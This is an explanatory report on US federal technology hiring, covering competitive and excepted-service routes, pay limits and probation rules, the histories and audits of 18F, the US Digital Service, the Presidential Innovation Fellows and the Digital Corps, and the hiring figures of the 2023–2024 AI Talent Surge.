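# US federal tech-talent programs and the AI Talent Surge of 2023–2024

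## Why the federal government struggles to hire technical experts

Ordinary federal hiring is slow, and federal pay tops out well below what a senior engineer can earn elsewhere. Federal tech-talent programs are ways around these obstacles. They recruit software engineers, designers, data scientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence specialists, mostly for a few years at a time. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program began in 2012. 18F, an in-house software consultancy, and the US Digital Service, based at the White House, followed in 2014. The US Digital Corps later added a route for people early in their careers. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 launched the AI Talent Surge, a government-wide hiring drive. The second Trump administration dismantled or remade much of this in 2025, then opened its own recruiting program, the US Tech Force.

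Some federal AI jobs involve using the technology, while others involve evaluating it. Government Executive reported in *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that the Patent and Trademark Office was using AI to compare new applications with existing patents, and that people who joined through the Surge would also help write AI policy. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, and a regulator who cannot interpret a developer's test results has little choice but to trust them. Agencies that fund research need scientists who can tell good projects from bad ones. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets and supervises federal hiring rules, asked 24 agencies about their staffing for its fiscal 2024 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. Officials at those agencies worried about competing with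 private employers and keeping the people they hired.

### One applicant's path

A machine-learning engineer who wants to build fraud-detection tools at a federal department would, by default, be hired through the competitive service, the ordinary civil service, which held about 1.2 million people in September 2024. Congress created it with the Pendleton Act of 1883 to replace jobs for political friends with open competition, and many of the steps that now frustrate applicants exist to prevent favoritism. *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes those steps as of December 2025.

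Federal agencies must complete several steps before they can advertise a technical job. Under an October 2025 executive order, a hiring committee in each agency must approve every vacancy. Staff then analyze the job's tasks and the skills they require, and use OPM's standards to assign an occupational series, a title and a grade, which determines the pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) lists inaccurate or outdated job descriptions as a common problem, and an old description may not fit machine learning at all. The agency then posts the announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site. For jobs at grade GS-5 and above, the administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 added four essay questions, including one about how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders.

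Assessment is the hiring step where the rules have changed most. For years, many agencies scored applicants on how they rated their own skills, often from 1 to 5. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied only on that questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. An engineer who honestly claimed a 3 could lose to a generalist who claimed 5s, without anyone with technical expertise reviewing either application. In the Chance to Compete Act of December 2024, Congress ordered OPM to plan a move to technical assessments. The Merit Hiring Plan then barred agencies from ranking applicants on self-ratings without OPM's permission, and every competitive hire must now include at least one technical or alternative assessment.

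The agency rates and ranks all qualified applicants. From 2010 it sorted them into categories such as "best qualified" and "well qualified." The Office of Personnel Management finalized the "rule of many" in September 2025. Under this rule, the agency sets a cut-off, which can be a score, a number of applicants, or a percentage of applicants, and sends the hiring manager everyone who meets it.

Veterans' preference reorders that list. Most eligible veterans get 5 extra points on a passing score, and those with a service-connected disability or a Purple Heart get 10. Veterans whose disability entitles them to compensation at 10% or more go to the top, except for scientific and professional jobs at GS-9 and above. A manager who wants to pass over a veteran for a non-veteran lower on the list must file written reasons and get approval. The agency then interviews as many candidates as it likes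 and makes an offer.

Hiring took 101 days on average by the Federation's figures, with 55 days from the manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 more until the first day of work. FedManager, in *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*, reported almost the same average for fiscal 2023, four days longer than two years earlier. OPM's goal is 80 days. Even the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the rest of government for Congress, took about 103 days to fill its own key posts in fiscal 2024, according to its Office of Inspector General.

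A security clearance, if the job requires one, typically takes two to six months or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, and foreign business ties can lengthen the wait. Interim clearances let new hires start during the investigation, but agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance that final clearance will be denied. When an agency head or the White House treats a case as urgent, the process can take only days. So at least part of the delay comes from priorities and staffing, and could be shortened without a new law.

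### Faster routes and what they skip

Managers can avoid parts of this process, though in fiscal 2024 about a quarter of them did not know which flexibilities they had.

Direct hire authority is permission from OPM to fill scarce-skill jobs in the competitive service without rating and ranking applicants. Because applicants aren't ranked, veterans' preference doesn't apply. The agency must still give public notice and check that the person is qualified, and it can offer the same permanent appointment that other hires get. OPM granted this authority for certain AI jobs during the Surge. A related authority for recent graduates covers jobs up to GS-11, but OPM caps its use at 15% of an agency's comparable competitive appointments in the previous year.

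Agencies fill excepted-service jobs outside the ordinary competitive process. The Tech Force relies on Schedule A, a category of the excepted service for jobs where OPM considers the usual examination impracticable. An agency may still give a technical test and hold interviews, but the Institute for Law & AI estimated that these could add as little as a few weeks. The drawback is that an excepted employee who wants a permanent job in the competitive service must usually go through the full competition for it, unless the program grants "non-competitive eligibility," the status that Peace Corps alumni have.

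A fixed term limits how long a job lasts more than it changes how someone is hired. Agencies can set terms in either the competitive or the excepted service, but they must still rate and rank applicants for a term job in the competitive service unless direct hire applies. A fixed term does let the agency avoid a permanent commitment, which suits projects with an end date and engineers who would work for the government for two years but not thirty.

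An agency can avoid hiring altogether by borrowing an employee from another agency, an arrangement called a detail. The General Services Administration (GSA), for instance, formally employed the Digital Corps fellows and lent them to partner agencies for the whole fellowship. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets universities, state and local governments and eligible nonprofits lend people to agencies for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. The person can stay on the home payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the salary, which avoids both competitive hiring and the federal pay scale. Private companies, which employ many of the AI engineers agencies want, cannot lend people under the act.

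None of these routes does away with the clearance.

### Pay and its ceiling

Faster hiring does not raise the salary either. Most white-collar federal staff are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. Locality pay adds a percentage that depends on the area. In 2026 it is 33.94% in Washington and 46.34% around San Francisco, as FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* shows. By law, the total cannot exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That rate is now $197,200.

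In Washington, pay for a GS-15, the top grade, starts at $169,279 and reaches the pay ceiling at step 6, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. Without the ceiling, step 10 would pay about $220,000. In San Francisco, where private demand for engineers is strongest, the same calculation puts the ceiling at step 3. President Trump's pay plan of August 2026 freezes base and locality rates for 2027, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel*.

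The Federal Salary Council, an advisory body, calculated that federal employees in 2024 earned on average 24.72% less than people in similar private jobs, Government Executive (2025) reported. If that average held for a senior engineer at the $197,200 pay ceiling, a similar private job would pay about $262,000, or $65,000 more. But the average covers every kind of federal job, and employers in 2024 said they would pay 35% to 43% more for AI skills, according to HR Dive. Adding that premium brings the private salary to roughly $354,000 to $375,000.

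This estimate is rough because it is based on stated willingness to pay rather than actual salaries, and it excludes company stock. Still, it is close to what the government itself considers a market rate for scarce experts. In May 2026, President Trump approved pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people in national security investment programs, though these are not AI engineering jobs.

The government can narrow the pay gap in several ways. OPM can set special salary rates for hard-to-fill occupations, but the same $197,200 ceiling applies, so these rates help junior and mid-level staff more than senior ones. An agency can also offer a recruitment incentive of up to 25% of basic pay for each year of a service agreement, for at most four years. An engineer at the ceiling could receive an extra $49,300 a year, bringing annual pay to $246,500, just under the usual $253,100 limit on a year's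 combined pay. Senior-level and scientific posts outside the General Schedule pay up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system, according to OPM director Scott Kupor's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (2025).

Critical position pay goes further, but is only for jobs that demand an extremely high level of expertise and matter to an important agency mission. Since 26 August 2026, agencies have been able to request up to $253,100 without showing "exceptional circumstances." Anything higher needs written approval from OPM's director, where it once needed the president's. Congress capped the authority at 800 positions across government, far more than agencies have used. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) records authorizations for 65 positions in 2025 and only 25 people receiving such pay. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, blamed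 the low use on unnecessary rules and approvals. Budgets may also contribute, since agencies have to fund the extra salary themselves.

### Easier to hire, easier to dismiss

Several of the faster hiring routes also leave people with weaker job protection, at least for a while. An agency can remove a fully protected employee only for a reason that promotes the efficiency of the service. It must normally give 30 days' written notice, a chance to answer and a written decision, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. New hires get these rights only after a probationary period, called a trial period in the excepted service. Its length depends on the appointment and, in the excepted service, on veterans' preference.

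| Appointee | When full protection begins | Appeal to OPM before then |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or direct hire, competitive service | After one year | Yes, on narrow grounds |
| Term employee, competitive service | After one year, but the job still ends with the term | Yes, on narrow grounds |
| Schedule A, with veterans' preference | After one year in the same or similar work | No |
| Schedule A, without veterans' preference | After two years, and never under a temporary appointment of two years or less | No |
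| Employee on detail | Depends on the job at the home agency; the borrower can end the loan | Depends on the home job |
| University or nonprofit employee on loan, still on the home payroll | No federal job protection; either side can end the loan | No |

Appeal rights, shown in the fourth row, matter most for fellowships. A fellow without veterans' preference on a two-year temporary Schedule A appointment can serve the full term without gaining the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An engineer hired through direct-hire authority gains that right after a year.

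Probation became harsher in 2025. Before then, an agency had to base a dismissal on performance or conduct and tell the employee what was wrong. Executive Order 14284, issued in April 2025, reversed the default, as GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) explains. Employees now lose their jobs when probation ends unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days, that keeping them serves the public interest. The agency may consider its own needs as well as the employee's work, and it no longer has to give its conclusions about that work. OPM held that the order also removed the existing right of appeal until a new rule took effect.

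OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, which covers dismissals from 2 September 2026, limits appeals to four groups. The only excepted-service employees included are those on Veterans Recruitment Appointments. They can allege discrimination based on party politics or marital status, or argue that the agency skipped required steps when it fired them over something that predated the job. They must prove their case and cannot demand documents through discovery. Complaints about race, sex or other protected characteristics still go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

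OPM now decides these appeals in place of the board. OPM (2026) argued that the change would make decisions faster. It promised initial decisions within 60 days of the written record closing and noted that the board resolved only 55.8% of its fiscal 2025 cases within 120 days. It also said it would keep its adjudicators separate from anyone involved in a dismissal. But OPM answers to the president, whose policies it carries out. In September 2025, a federal court held that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary staff, which it had done earlier that year. The government has appealed.

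Employees past probation have also lost job protections. Under rules from the summer of 2026, OPM can itself remove staff across government over suitability and conduct, with most avenues of appeal closed (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*). Appeals against layoffs are also moving from the board to OPM.

The effect of probationary status alone is less clear. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, about 19% of probationary employees left during 2025, compared with 15% of all staff. Nearly four in five of the probationary employees who left resigned or retired, many perhaps under pressure. About 18% of departures were involuntary, a share that was almost the same in both groups.

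## Four programs: Innovation Fellows, 18F, the Digital Service and the Digital Corps

The failure of HealthCare.gov was a major reason for the push to employ more engineers directly in the federal government. The site opened on 1 October 2013 to sell health insurance under the Affordable Care Act in states that had not set up their own marketplaces. Outages began within two hours, and only six people chose a plan that day.

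### The HealthCare.gov rescue

About 250,000 people were on HealthCare.gov at once, five times as many as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, had planned for. HHS OIG (2017), the health department's inspector general, traced the worst early bottleneck to the system that created accounts and checked identities, though officials had first blamed the number of visitors. QSSI, the contractor that built the system, said it had not known that every visitor had to pass through it and had underestimated the capacity needed. Programmers trying to repair the rest of the site had to use the same overloaded system, so at first they could not see how bad the code behind it was.

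Contractors watched their own systems from separate command centers, and nobody had an overview of the whole site. One engineer recalled that the team often learned from CNN that the site was down. A government shutdown began the morning the site launched and lasted 16 days, leaving key CMS offices with about a third of their staff.

Three weeks after the launch, the health department put a new manager in charge, and the US chief technology officer recruited a small team of engineers and executives from leading technology firms. They worked beside CMS staff and contractors in what became a single operations center. One group worked on capacity and speed, and another on software defects. Managers assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. When the software produced an error, policy staff explained what it was supposed to do.

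The team chose to repair the existing code because starting again would have taken too long. CMS bought monitoring tools and hired QSSI to coordinate the other contractors. It also paid separate developers to start building replacements for the account system, the application form and the plan-shopping tool, in case the originals failed again.

In early November the site worked 42% of the time. By the end of the month it worked more than 90% of the time and could handle over 35,000 users at once. When the first enrollment period closed in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. CMS first valued its six main contracts at $464 million, but by early 2014 it valued them at $824 million. The largest software contract grew from $58 million to $207 million. These totals cover the whole project, so they don't show how much the rescue or the outside engineers cost.

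It is also hard to say how much of the recovery those engineers caused, because the shutdown ended, new managers arrived, and contractors added computing capacity, all within about six weeks. HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical cause of the failure, and one CMS official said the agency had needed "an organizational surge" rather than a technological one. Before the launch, no one at CMS had both the knowledge to assess the whole project and the authority to change its course, and the rescue provided both.

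In *Improving and Simplifying Digital Services* (2014), the White House presented the new US Digital Service as a way to build on that success and named Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from the rescue team, to lead it. Two other programs were already running by then.

### Four ways to bring people in

The Obama administration created the Presidential Innovation Fellows program in 2012, more than a year before the HealthCare.gov failure. Its purpose was to place private-sector technologists in agencies for six to twelve months, each to work on a particular problem. At the Census Bureau, for example, fellows worked on making maps and geographic data easier for the public to use. The program moved from OPM to GSA in spring 2013, according to *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), a review by GSA's inspector general. Host agencies paid for the fellows' time, but in 2016 GSA was still trying to collect $48,321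 from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 616 hours of one fellow's work.

Congress gave the Innovation Fellows program a permanent legal basis in the TALENT Act of 2017, which President Barack Obama signed on his last day in office. The act requires GSA to continue the program and the program's director to appoint fellows for between six months and two years. Agencies must have each fellow work closely with senior officials, which suits experienced advisers more than extra programmers. But the act authorizes no additional money, and it requires the director to cap the number of fellows without setting a minimum. A later administration could not lawfully abolish the program on its own, but it could probably shrink it to a handful of people.

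18F grew out of talks in early 2013 about a larger team of technologists at GSA. The agency announced it in March 2014 and named it after its headquarters at 1800 F Street in Washington. 18F was a consultancy that other agencies approached with projects. It decided whether to take each one and charged the client by the hour. From fiscal 2016, the hourly rate was $146 for a junior employee at grade GS-7 and $205 for an employee at GS-15.

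At first, 18F mostly built software, such as an app for the Department of Energy that helped people in disaster areas find fuel. Later it also taught agencies how to buy software, and it drafted the health department's request for proposals for a child welfare data system. Aaron Snow, its executive director, said in 2016 that he eventually wanted 18F to stop building software for clients altogether.

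18F hired nearly all its staff through Schedule A, for two years with the option of two more. GSA OIG counted 201 staff in March 2016, about four-fifths of them at GS-14 or GS-15, the top two grades. *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), GAO testimony to Congress, gives 173 for the same month. The difference may be the Innovation Fellows, who belonged to 18F administratively but whom GAO treated as a separate program. By its tenth anniversary in March 2024, 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and a few other federal bodies. By early 2025 it had shrunk to about 85 people, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*. It belonged to GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS), formed in 2016, and no statute required GSA to keep it.

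The Digital Service was founded in August 2014 within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Unlike 18F, which needed paying clients, it could seek out troubled projects itself. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *USDS 2016 Impact Report* (2016), it chose projects first by what would do the most good for the most people in the greatest need, then considered cost and whether other agencies could reuse the result. Its early projects included disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs, visa processing, Medicare payments and further work on HealthCare.gov.

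Most of the Digital Service's staff also came through Schedule A, for terms of one to four years, and there were about 220 of them in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025). Its funding came mainly from annual appropriations to a White House technology account. In fiscal 2016 Congress put $30 million into that account, of which $14 million went to the Digital Service. The Biden administration later asked Congress to let agencies contribute up to $30 million for the team's services, but Congress did not agree. Congress also never established the Digital Service by statute. The Obama administration had created it, and a later president could reorganize it by executive order.

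The Innovation Fellows, 18F and the Digital Service all relied on experienced people who would soon leave. Of 18F's 201 staff in March 2016, only ten were at grade GS-11 or below. GSA designed the US Digital Corps, launched in 2021, for people at the start of their careers. GSA lent fellows to agencies for two years, after which they were meant to move into permanent federal jobs. If that worked, the agency would keep the person and what they had learned, which it could not do with a one-year adviser or a visiting White House team. Like 18F and the Digital Service, the Corps had no statute of its own, so the Innovation Fellows program was the only one of the four that an administration could not abolish without Congress.

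### Satisfied clients and unpaid bills

The people who used 18F and the Digital Service mostly liked them. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016), the full review that followed Powner's testimony, surveyed the managers of 32 projects that 18F had worked on and 13 that the Digital Service had. Of the 26 who answered about 18F, 23 were satisfied and three were moderately dissatisfied. All nine who answered about the Digital Service were satisfied. 18F's *GAO report shows satisfied customers, areas for improvement* (2016) called the survey "solid data" that the team was on the right track.

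18F did not recover its costs, although its clients' satisfaction is good evidence that its work was useful. GSA funded 18F from its Acquisition Services Fund, which recovers its costs through agency fees, and expected 18F to earn back everything it spent. GSA's inspector general began a review in December 2015 after several senior GSA officials raised concerns about how 18F was managed.

| Fiscal year | Revenue 18F projected | Revenue it earned | Spending | Loss |
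|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.8 million | None | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| 2015 | $32.6 million | $22.3 million | $31.8 million | $9.5 million |
| 2016, first nine months | $84.2 million (full year) | $27.8 million | $41.3 million | $13.5 million |

GSA's inspector general blamed poor forecasts, rapid hiring and the way staff spent their time. Staff spent only 48% of their hours on projects that a client paid for. The rest included leave and training, but also 727 hours on 18F's logo and branding and almost 14,000 hours on publicity, which it valued at $2.3 million.

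Those embarrassing examples explain less of the loss than they seem to. 18F's financial model assumed that staff would bill only 50% to 53% of their time. If they had reached 53% at the same prices, revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2016 would have been roughly $31 million, still more than $10 million short of costs. Prices that did not cover costs probably mattered more. 18F set them partly to avoid discouraging demand. Hiring then increased the losses, as the staff grew from 33 to 201 in two years.

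GSA's leaders replied that many programs in the fund lose money at first and that some were not expected to break even within five years. They also said they were disappointed by 18F's forecasts. By July 2016, 18F had moved its break-even date from 2019 to 2020.

Unsigned agreements were a more serious legal problem. In half of the 202 agreements that GSA OIG examined, the period of work began before everyone had signed, in one case 287 days before. Staff logged at least 21,789 billable hours on such projects before signing, worth between $1.3 million and $4.4 million, which clients might have refused to pay. GSA's lawyers had warned 18F at least 22 times. An 18F manager explained that an agreement took 35 to 65 days to complete and that clients often needed help immediately.

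The signature had a purpose. Under the Economy Act, one of the laws 18F relied on, a client agency must first determine that a private company could not do the work as cheaply or conveniently. In a 2017 report on the inspector general's findings, GSA concluded that 18F's practices had violated the act and amounted to gross mismanagement, but not to a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority.

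18F thanked the inspector general, said it had grown quickly while concentrating on delivery, and brought in an independent reviewer to examine its finances (18F, 2016). Its corrective plan began with tighter timekeeping controls and a procedure for reviewing internal projects (18F, 2017).

### Security rules and Login.gov

A second investigation, GSA OIG (2017), examined security and found that GSA had not approved 86% of the software 18F was using. None of 18F's 18 information systems had proper authorization for the whole review period, from June 2015 to July 2016, and at least two of them held personal information. 18F had set up its own approval process in place of GSA's, and its infrastructure director had appointed himself 18F's security officer. 18F had also made technology purchases and agreements worth more than $24.8 million without the required review by GSA's chief information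 officer. The inspector general also faulted the chief information officer for failing to make 18F follow the rules.

*Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (Nextgov, 2017) quotes an 18F employee who said the report was about compliance and had "nothing to do with security." The employee said the inspector general had never assessed how good 18F's own vetting was. That is a fair point about what the investigation tested, but GSA's process included a security review, and by bypassing it 18F became the only judge of whether its systems were safe. GSA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

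The Login.gov case is harder to defend as impatience with paperwork. Login.gov is a TTS service that lets people use one account across many government websites. It can also verify their identity, which agencies that pay benefits need to prevent fraud. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that client agencies had received false assurances that Login.gov met a federal standard for verifying identity, known as Identity Assurance Level 2. Federal News Network attributed the deception to 18F, but the inspector general's report did not.

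In testimony that March, GSA (2023) accepted all the recommendations and pointed out that its own leaders had referred the matter to the inspector general in early 2022. GSA took longer to correct the problem, announcing in October 2024 that an independent assessor had certified a new version of the service (*General Services Administration's announces certification of Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2) compliance*, 2024). The new version compares a live selfie with the photo on the user's identity document, or lets the user verify in person at a post office.

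Agencies had kept using Login.gov in the meantime. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) reported that 21 of 24 major agencies used it to verify identities, and GSA counted more than 300 million sign-ins a year. This heavy use shows that agencies needed a shared service and that many of them depended on TTS to describe it honestly.

### What anyone measured

GAO's main criticism in 2016 was that neither 18F nor the Digital Service could show what it had achieved overall. Some of their goals described activities rather than results, and the Digital Service had measured its progress on only one of its goals. GAO asked both to set targets and report against them.

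GSA eventually gave 18F six goals tied to results, including full recovery of its costs, and by fiscal 2020 18F's managers were reporting quarterly and annual figures. GAO then closed both of its recommendations to GSA.

The Digital Service, by contrast, told GAO in 2021 that its goals had never been meant to test whether it was fulfilling its mission, and that it preferred to report the problem, solution and impact of each project. OMB said in December 2022, and again in May 2024, that it would do nothing more about the recommendations. Reporting by project has some justification, because a visa system and a disability claims process have few measures in common. But it let the team choose which of its own results to report, and it gave Congress no total for money saved to compare with the team's budget.

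Lasting effects on agencies are even harder to measure. One rough test is whether agencies built digital teams of their own. The original plan was for the Digital Service to help them do this, so that expertise would remain when its staff left. Dickerson told a House hearing in 2016 that his teams did best when agency leaders supported them and when they worked closely with existing contractors, as Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016) reported. Both conditions depend on the agency as much as on the visiting engineers.

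President Obama's budget for fiscal 2016 proposed money for digital service teams at 25 agencies. Nine of them told GAO that they had no plans to set one up by September 2016, mostly because they had not received the money. By February 2021, only the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs had one.

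## The AI Talent Surge, 2023–2024

In 2023, the Biden administration decided that agencies needed artificial intelligence (AI) specialists quickly, and it turned to the existing talent programs and the agencies' own personnel offices. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks related to AI and addressed hiring in Section 10.2.

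### What section 10.2 required

The section set deadlines but no hiring targets. By mid-December 2023, OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had to decide where AI talent was most needed, and the Digital Service, the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps had to begin recruiting plans. Most of the remaining work fell to OPM. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave it 60 days to decide whether to allow direct hire for AI jobs, 90 days to organize a shared recruitment for several agencies, and 120 days to advise agencies on pay. Within 180 days, OPM had to issue guidance on hiring AI staff for their skills, so that people with unconventional academic backgrounds could compete. The order provided no money, so agencies had to use what Congress had already appropriated.

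The White House deputy chief of staff for policy convened a new AI and Tech Talent Task Force with OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force had to speed up hiring, track it and report to the president within 180 days. Its members came from OPM, TTS, the Presidential Personnel Office and the government's councils of personnel chiefs, chief data officers and chief AI officers, so largely the same people ran the Surge and reported on it.

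The Task Force counted "AI and AI-enabling roles," a broad category that includes data scientists and software engineers who build and test models, but also privacy lawyers, product managers, technical recruiters and economists who study AI's effects on society.

### How applicants got in

By February 2024, an application page on the government's AI.gov site had sent about 2,300 applications to the Digital Service, the Innovation Fellows, the Digital Corps and a Census Bureau technology team, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). Other people applied directly. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles at the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps alone in the two weeks after the order. AI applications to the Digital Service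 rose by 2,325%, but the Task Force did not give the starting number. Of the Digital Service's 3,109 new applicants, 507 had AI or AI-enabling expertise.

Agencies also recruited at career fairs called Tech to Gov. At the fall fair, 32 agencies advertised about 100 roles to 4,500 potential applicants and made over 100 hires, though the Task Force did not say how many were for AI work. A fair in April 2024 focused on AI. By October 2024, interest in the fairs exceeded their capacity, with over 2,000 people registered and about 3,400 on a waiting list (OPM, 2024).

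For data scientists, OPM organized the shared recruitment that the order required. Ten specialists from nine agencies worked out which skills the job needed and how to assess them. In January 2024, OPM posted a single announcement on USAJOBS, and agencies with similar vacancies could hire from one list of qualified candidates instead of each running its own competition.

OPM authorized direct hire for AI work on 29 December 2023, the last day of its 60-day limit. The Task Force listed six job series: IT specialist, computer scientist, computer engineer, management and program analyst, data scientist, and operations researcher. GAO named only the first four in its account of OPM's memo. The authority covered grades GS-9 to GS-15 and was to last until the end of 2028 unless OPM ended it sooner. It did not cover the lawyers, economists and recruiters who also counted toward the Surge.

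The same memo let agencies make temporary excepted-service appointments to carry out the order. According to the Task Force, these could last up to four years. Government Executive (2024) quoted examples that were mostly preparatory work, such as assessing an agency's AI capacity, studying its workforce and bringing technical staff on board. This route may therefore have suited the people organizing the Surge better than the people building models.

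*Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (Ahuja, 2024), the pay guidance OPM issued in February 2024, described only existing options. Agencies could start a well-qualified recruit at any of a grade's ten steps, repay up to $10,000 a year of the person's student loans, or count private-sector experience toward extra vacation. With OPM's approval, they could also raise the limit on recruitment incentives from 25% to 50% of basic pay. Agencies have to show that a job is hard to fill before they can offer a recruitment incentive, and the guidance saved some paperwork by accepting OPM's approval of direct hire as sufficient proof.

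### Direct hire at the DHS AI Corps

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used direct hire to recruit its AI Corps, a team of 50 technologists. Because direct hire does not require ranking applicants, the department could make an offer as soon as it found a qualified one.

Even so, hiring for the Corps was slow. In late July 2024, nearly seven months after OPM granted the authority, DHS announced that the first 15 members had started, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. Some were studying whether AI could forecast how supply-chain disruptions would affect public safety, and others were studying how generative AI could help investigate fentanyl and human trafficking. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported more than 30 members by the end of October, about three-fifths of the planned number.

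Other agencies often recruited without direct-hire authority. By April 2024, only about 30% of AI and AI-enabling job announcements since the order had used it. OPM did not grant the AI authority until two months into that period, and it never covered all the job types counted. One announcement can also fill several jobs, so the share of people hired this way may have been higher. In OPM's fiscal 2024 review, agencies also reported using fellowships and temporary staff assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. OPM gave agencies a separate direct-hire authority for science and cybersecurity jobs, which FedScoop reported also covered computer scientists, computer engineers and IT specialists. Because the two authorities overlapped, it is hard to tell how many hires depended on the AI authority.

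### Counting the hires

The Task Force reported to President Biden on 26 April 2024. The table below shows its figures, along with added totals for the three programs combined and for the end of August.

| Route | Hired by 31 March 2024 | Planned, April–August 2024 | Total by 31 August 2024 | Planned, September 2024–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Service | 1 | 7 | 8 | Not set |
| Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | 34 | Not set |
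| Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | 52 | Not set |
| Three programs together | 22 | 72 | 94 | Not set |
| Agencies directly | 150+ | None listed | 150+ | 500+ |
| All routes | 172+ | 72+ | 244+ | 500+ |

The Task Force wrote that the three programs were on track to bring in 94 people by the summer, counting 22 already hired and 72 still planned. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* described the figure correctly, but GAO later called the 94 "additional" hires. Adding 94 to the 172 hires already made gives 266, which counts 22 people twice, so the correct total is 244.

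The White House reported over 200 hires in late July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024) and over 250 at the end of October. OPM repeated the October figure two weeks later. These totals are minimums, but they suggest that hiring slowed from about 34 people a month in the first five months to about 11 a month in the next seven. If the Digital Corps brought in all 52 planned recruits, it accounted for about two-thirds of the hires after March.

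The Task Force planned for agencies to hire more than 500 additional people from September 2024 through September 2025, which would have brought the total to at least 744. Federal News Network treated 500 as the goal for the whole Surge and so described the government in July as nearly halfway there, but the July total was only a little over a quarter of 744, and the October total about a third. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) also read the 500 as a plan for the year from September 2024. That plan had more than eight months left when Biden left office, and some of the people already hired left during 2025.

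The agencies supplied their own hiring numbers, and nobody outside the government appears to have checked them. It is also unclear how many of the people counted were AI specialists. The Task Force gave a breakdown only for the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps, which expected 35 AI specialists and 51 people in AI-enabling roles. If the whole Surge had the same proportions, only about 100 of the 250 hires were specialists. It makes sense to count enabling roles, since agencies need privacy lawyers and product managers to use AI responsibly, but the White House called its October total "AI practitioners" without explaining whether the term still included them.

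The Task Force gave slightly inconsistent figures for the Digital Service. It wrote that the Digital Service had hired 23 new technologists and would bring in 8 more AI and AI-enabling experts by 1 May, but its table shows one AI or AI-enabling hire by the end of March and seven more by the end of August. The 23 were probably technologists of all kinds, and the "8 more" may include the one person already hired.

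The largest omission from the Surge figures is the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 people for AI and AI-enabling roles by fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal 2025, many times the civilian total. Because the figures cover civilian agencies, they give little information about the government's overall AI workforce.

### The "talent blip" warning

OPM might have had better numbers if it had finished work that Congress assigned it three years earlier. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OPM to identify the skills needed for AI work and to create an occupational series for it or update an existing one. OPM also had to estimate how many AI employees each agency had and forecast how many each would need in two and five years. Personnel records classify jobs by occupational series, so a dedicated AI series would have made it much easier to count AI staff without asking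 each agency.

The deadline for most of this passed in July 2022. OPM published the list of skills a year later. At a House hearing in January 2024, Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of the subcommittee on government technology, complained that OPM had neither identified the talent gaps nor created the job series, MeriTalk reported. A month earlier, GAO had recommended that OPM establish or update a job series.

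Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for authorizing direct hire but called the delays "puzzling" in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). He said that without a forecast and an occupational series, the talent surge could turn into a "talent blip." OPM replied that it had completed the estimates and forecasts, although GAO had found that OPM provided no documents to prove this. OPM also argued that a single AI series would not suit agencies with different needs, and promised a guide to classifying AI jobs instead.

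OPM had a point, since AI work is spread across many occupations and building models does not change a statistician's occupation. But Congress had also allowed it to update an existing series, and a guide does not do that either. OPM issued the guide on 29 April 2024 with *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024). That year it also surveyed federal employees who did AI work, used the results to publish a model of the skills involved, and gave nearly 18,000 federal employees basic AI training. These steps gave agencies a clearer idea of whom to hire. Yet when OPM listed its AI achievements in November 2024, it mentioned neither a new series nor a forecast.

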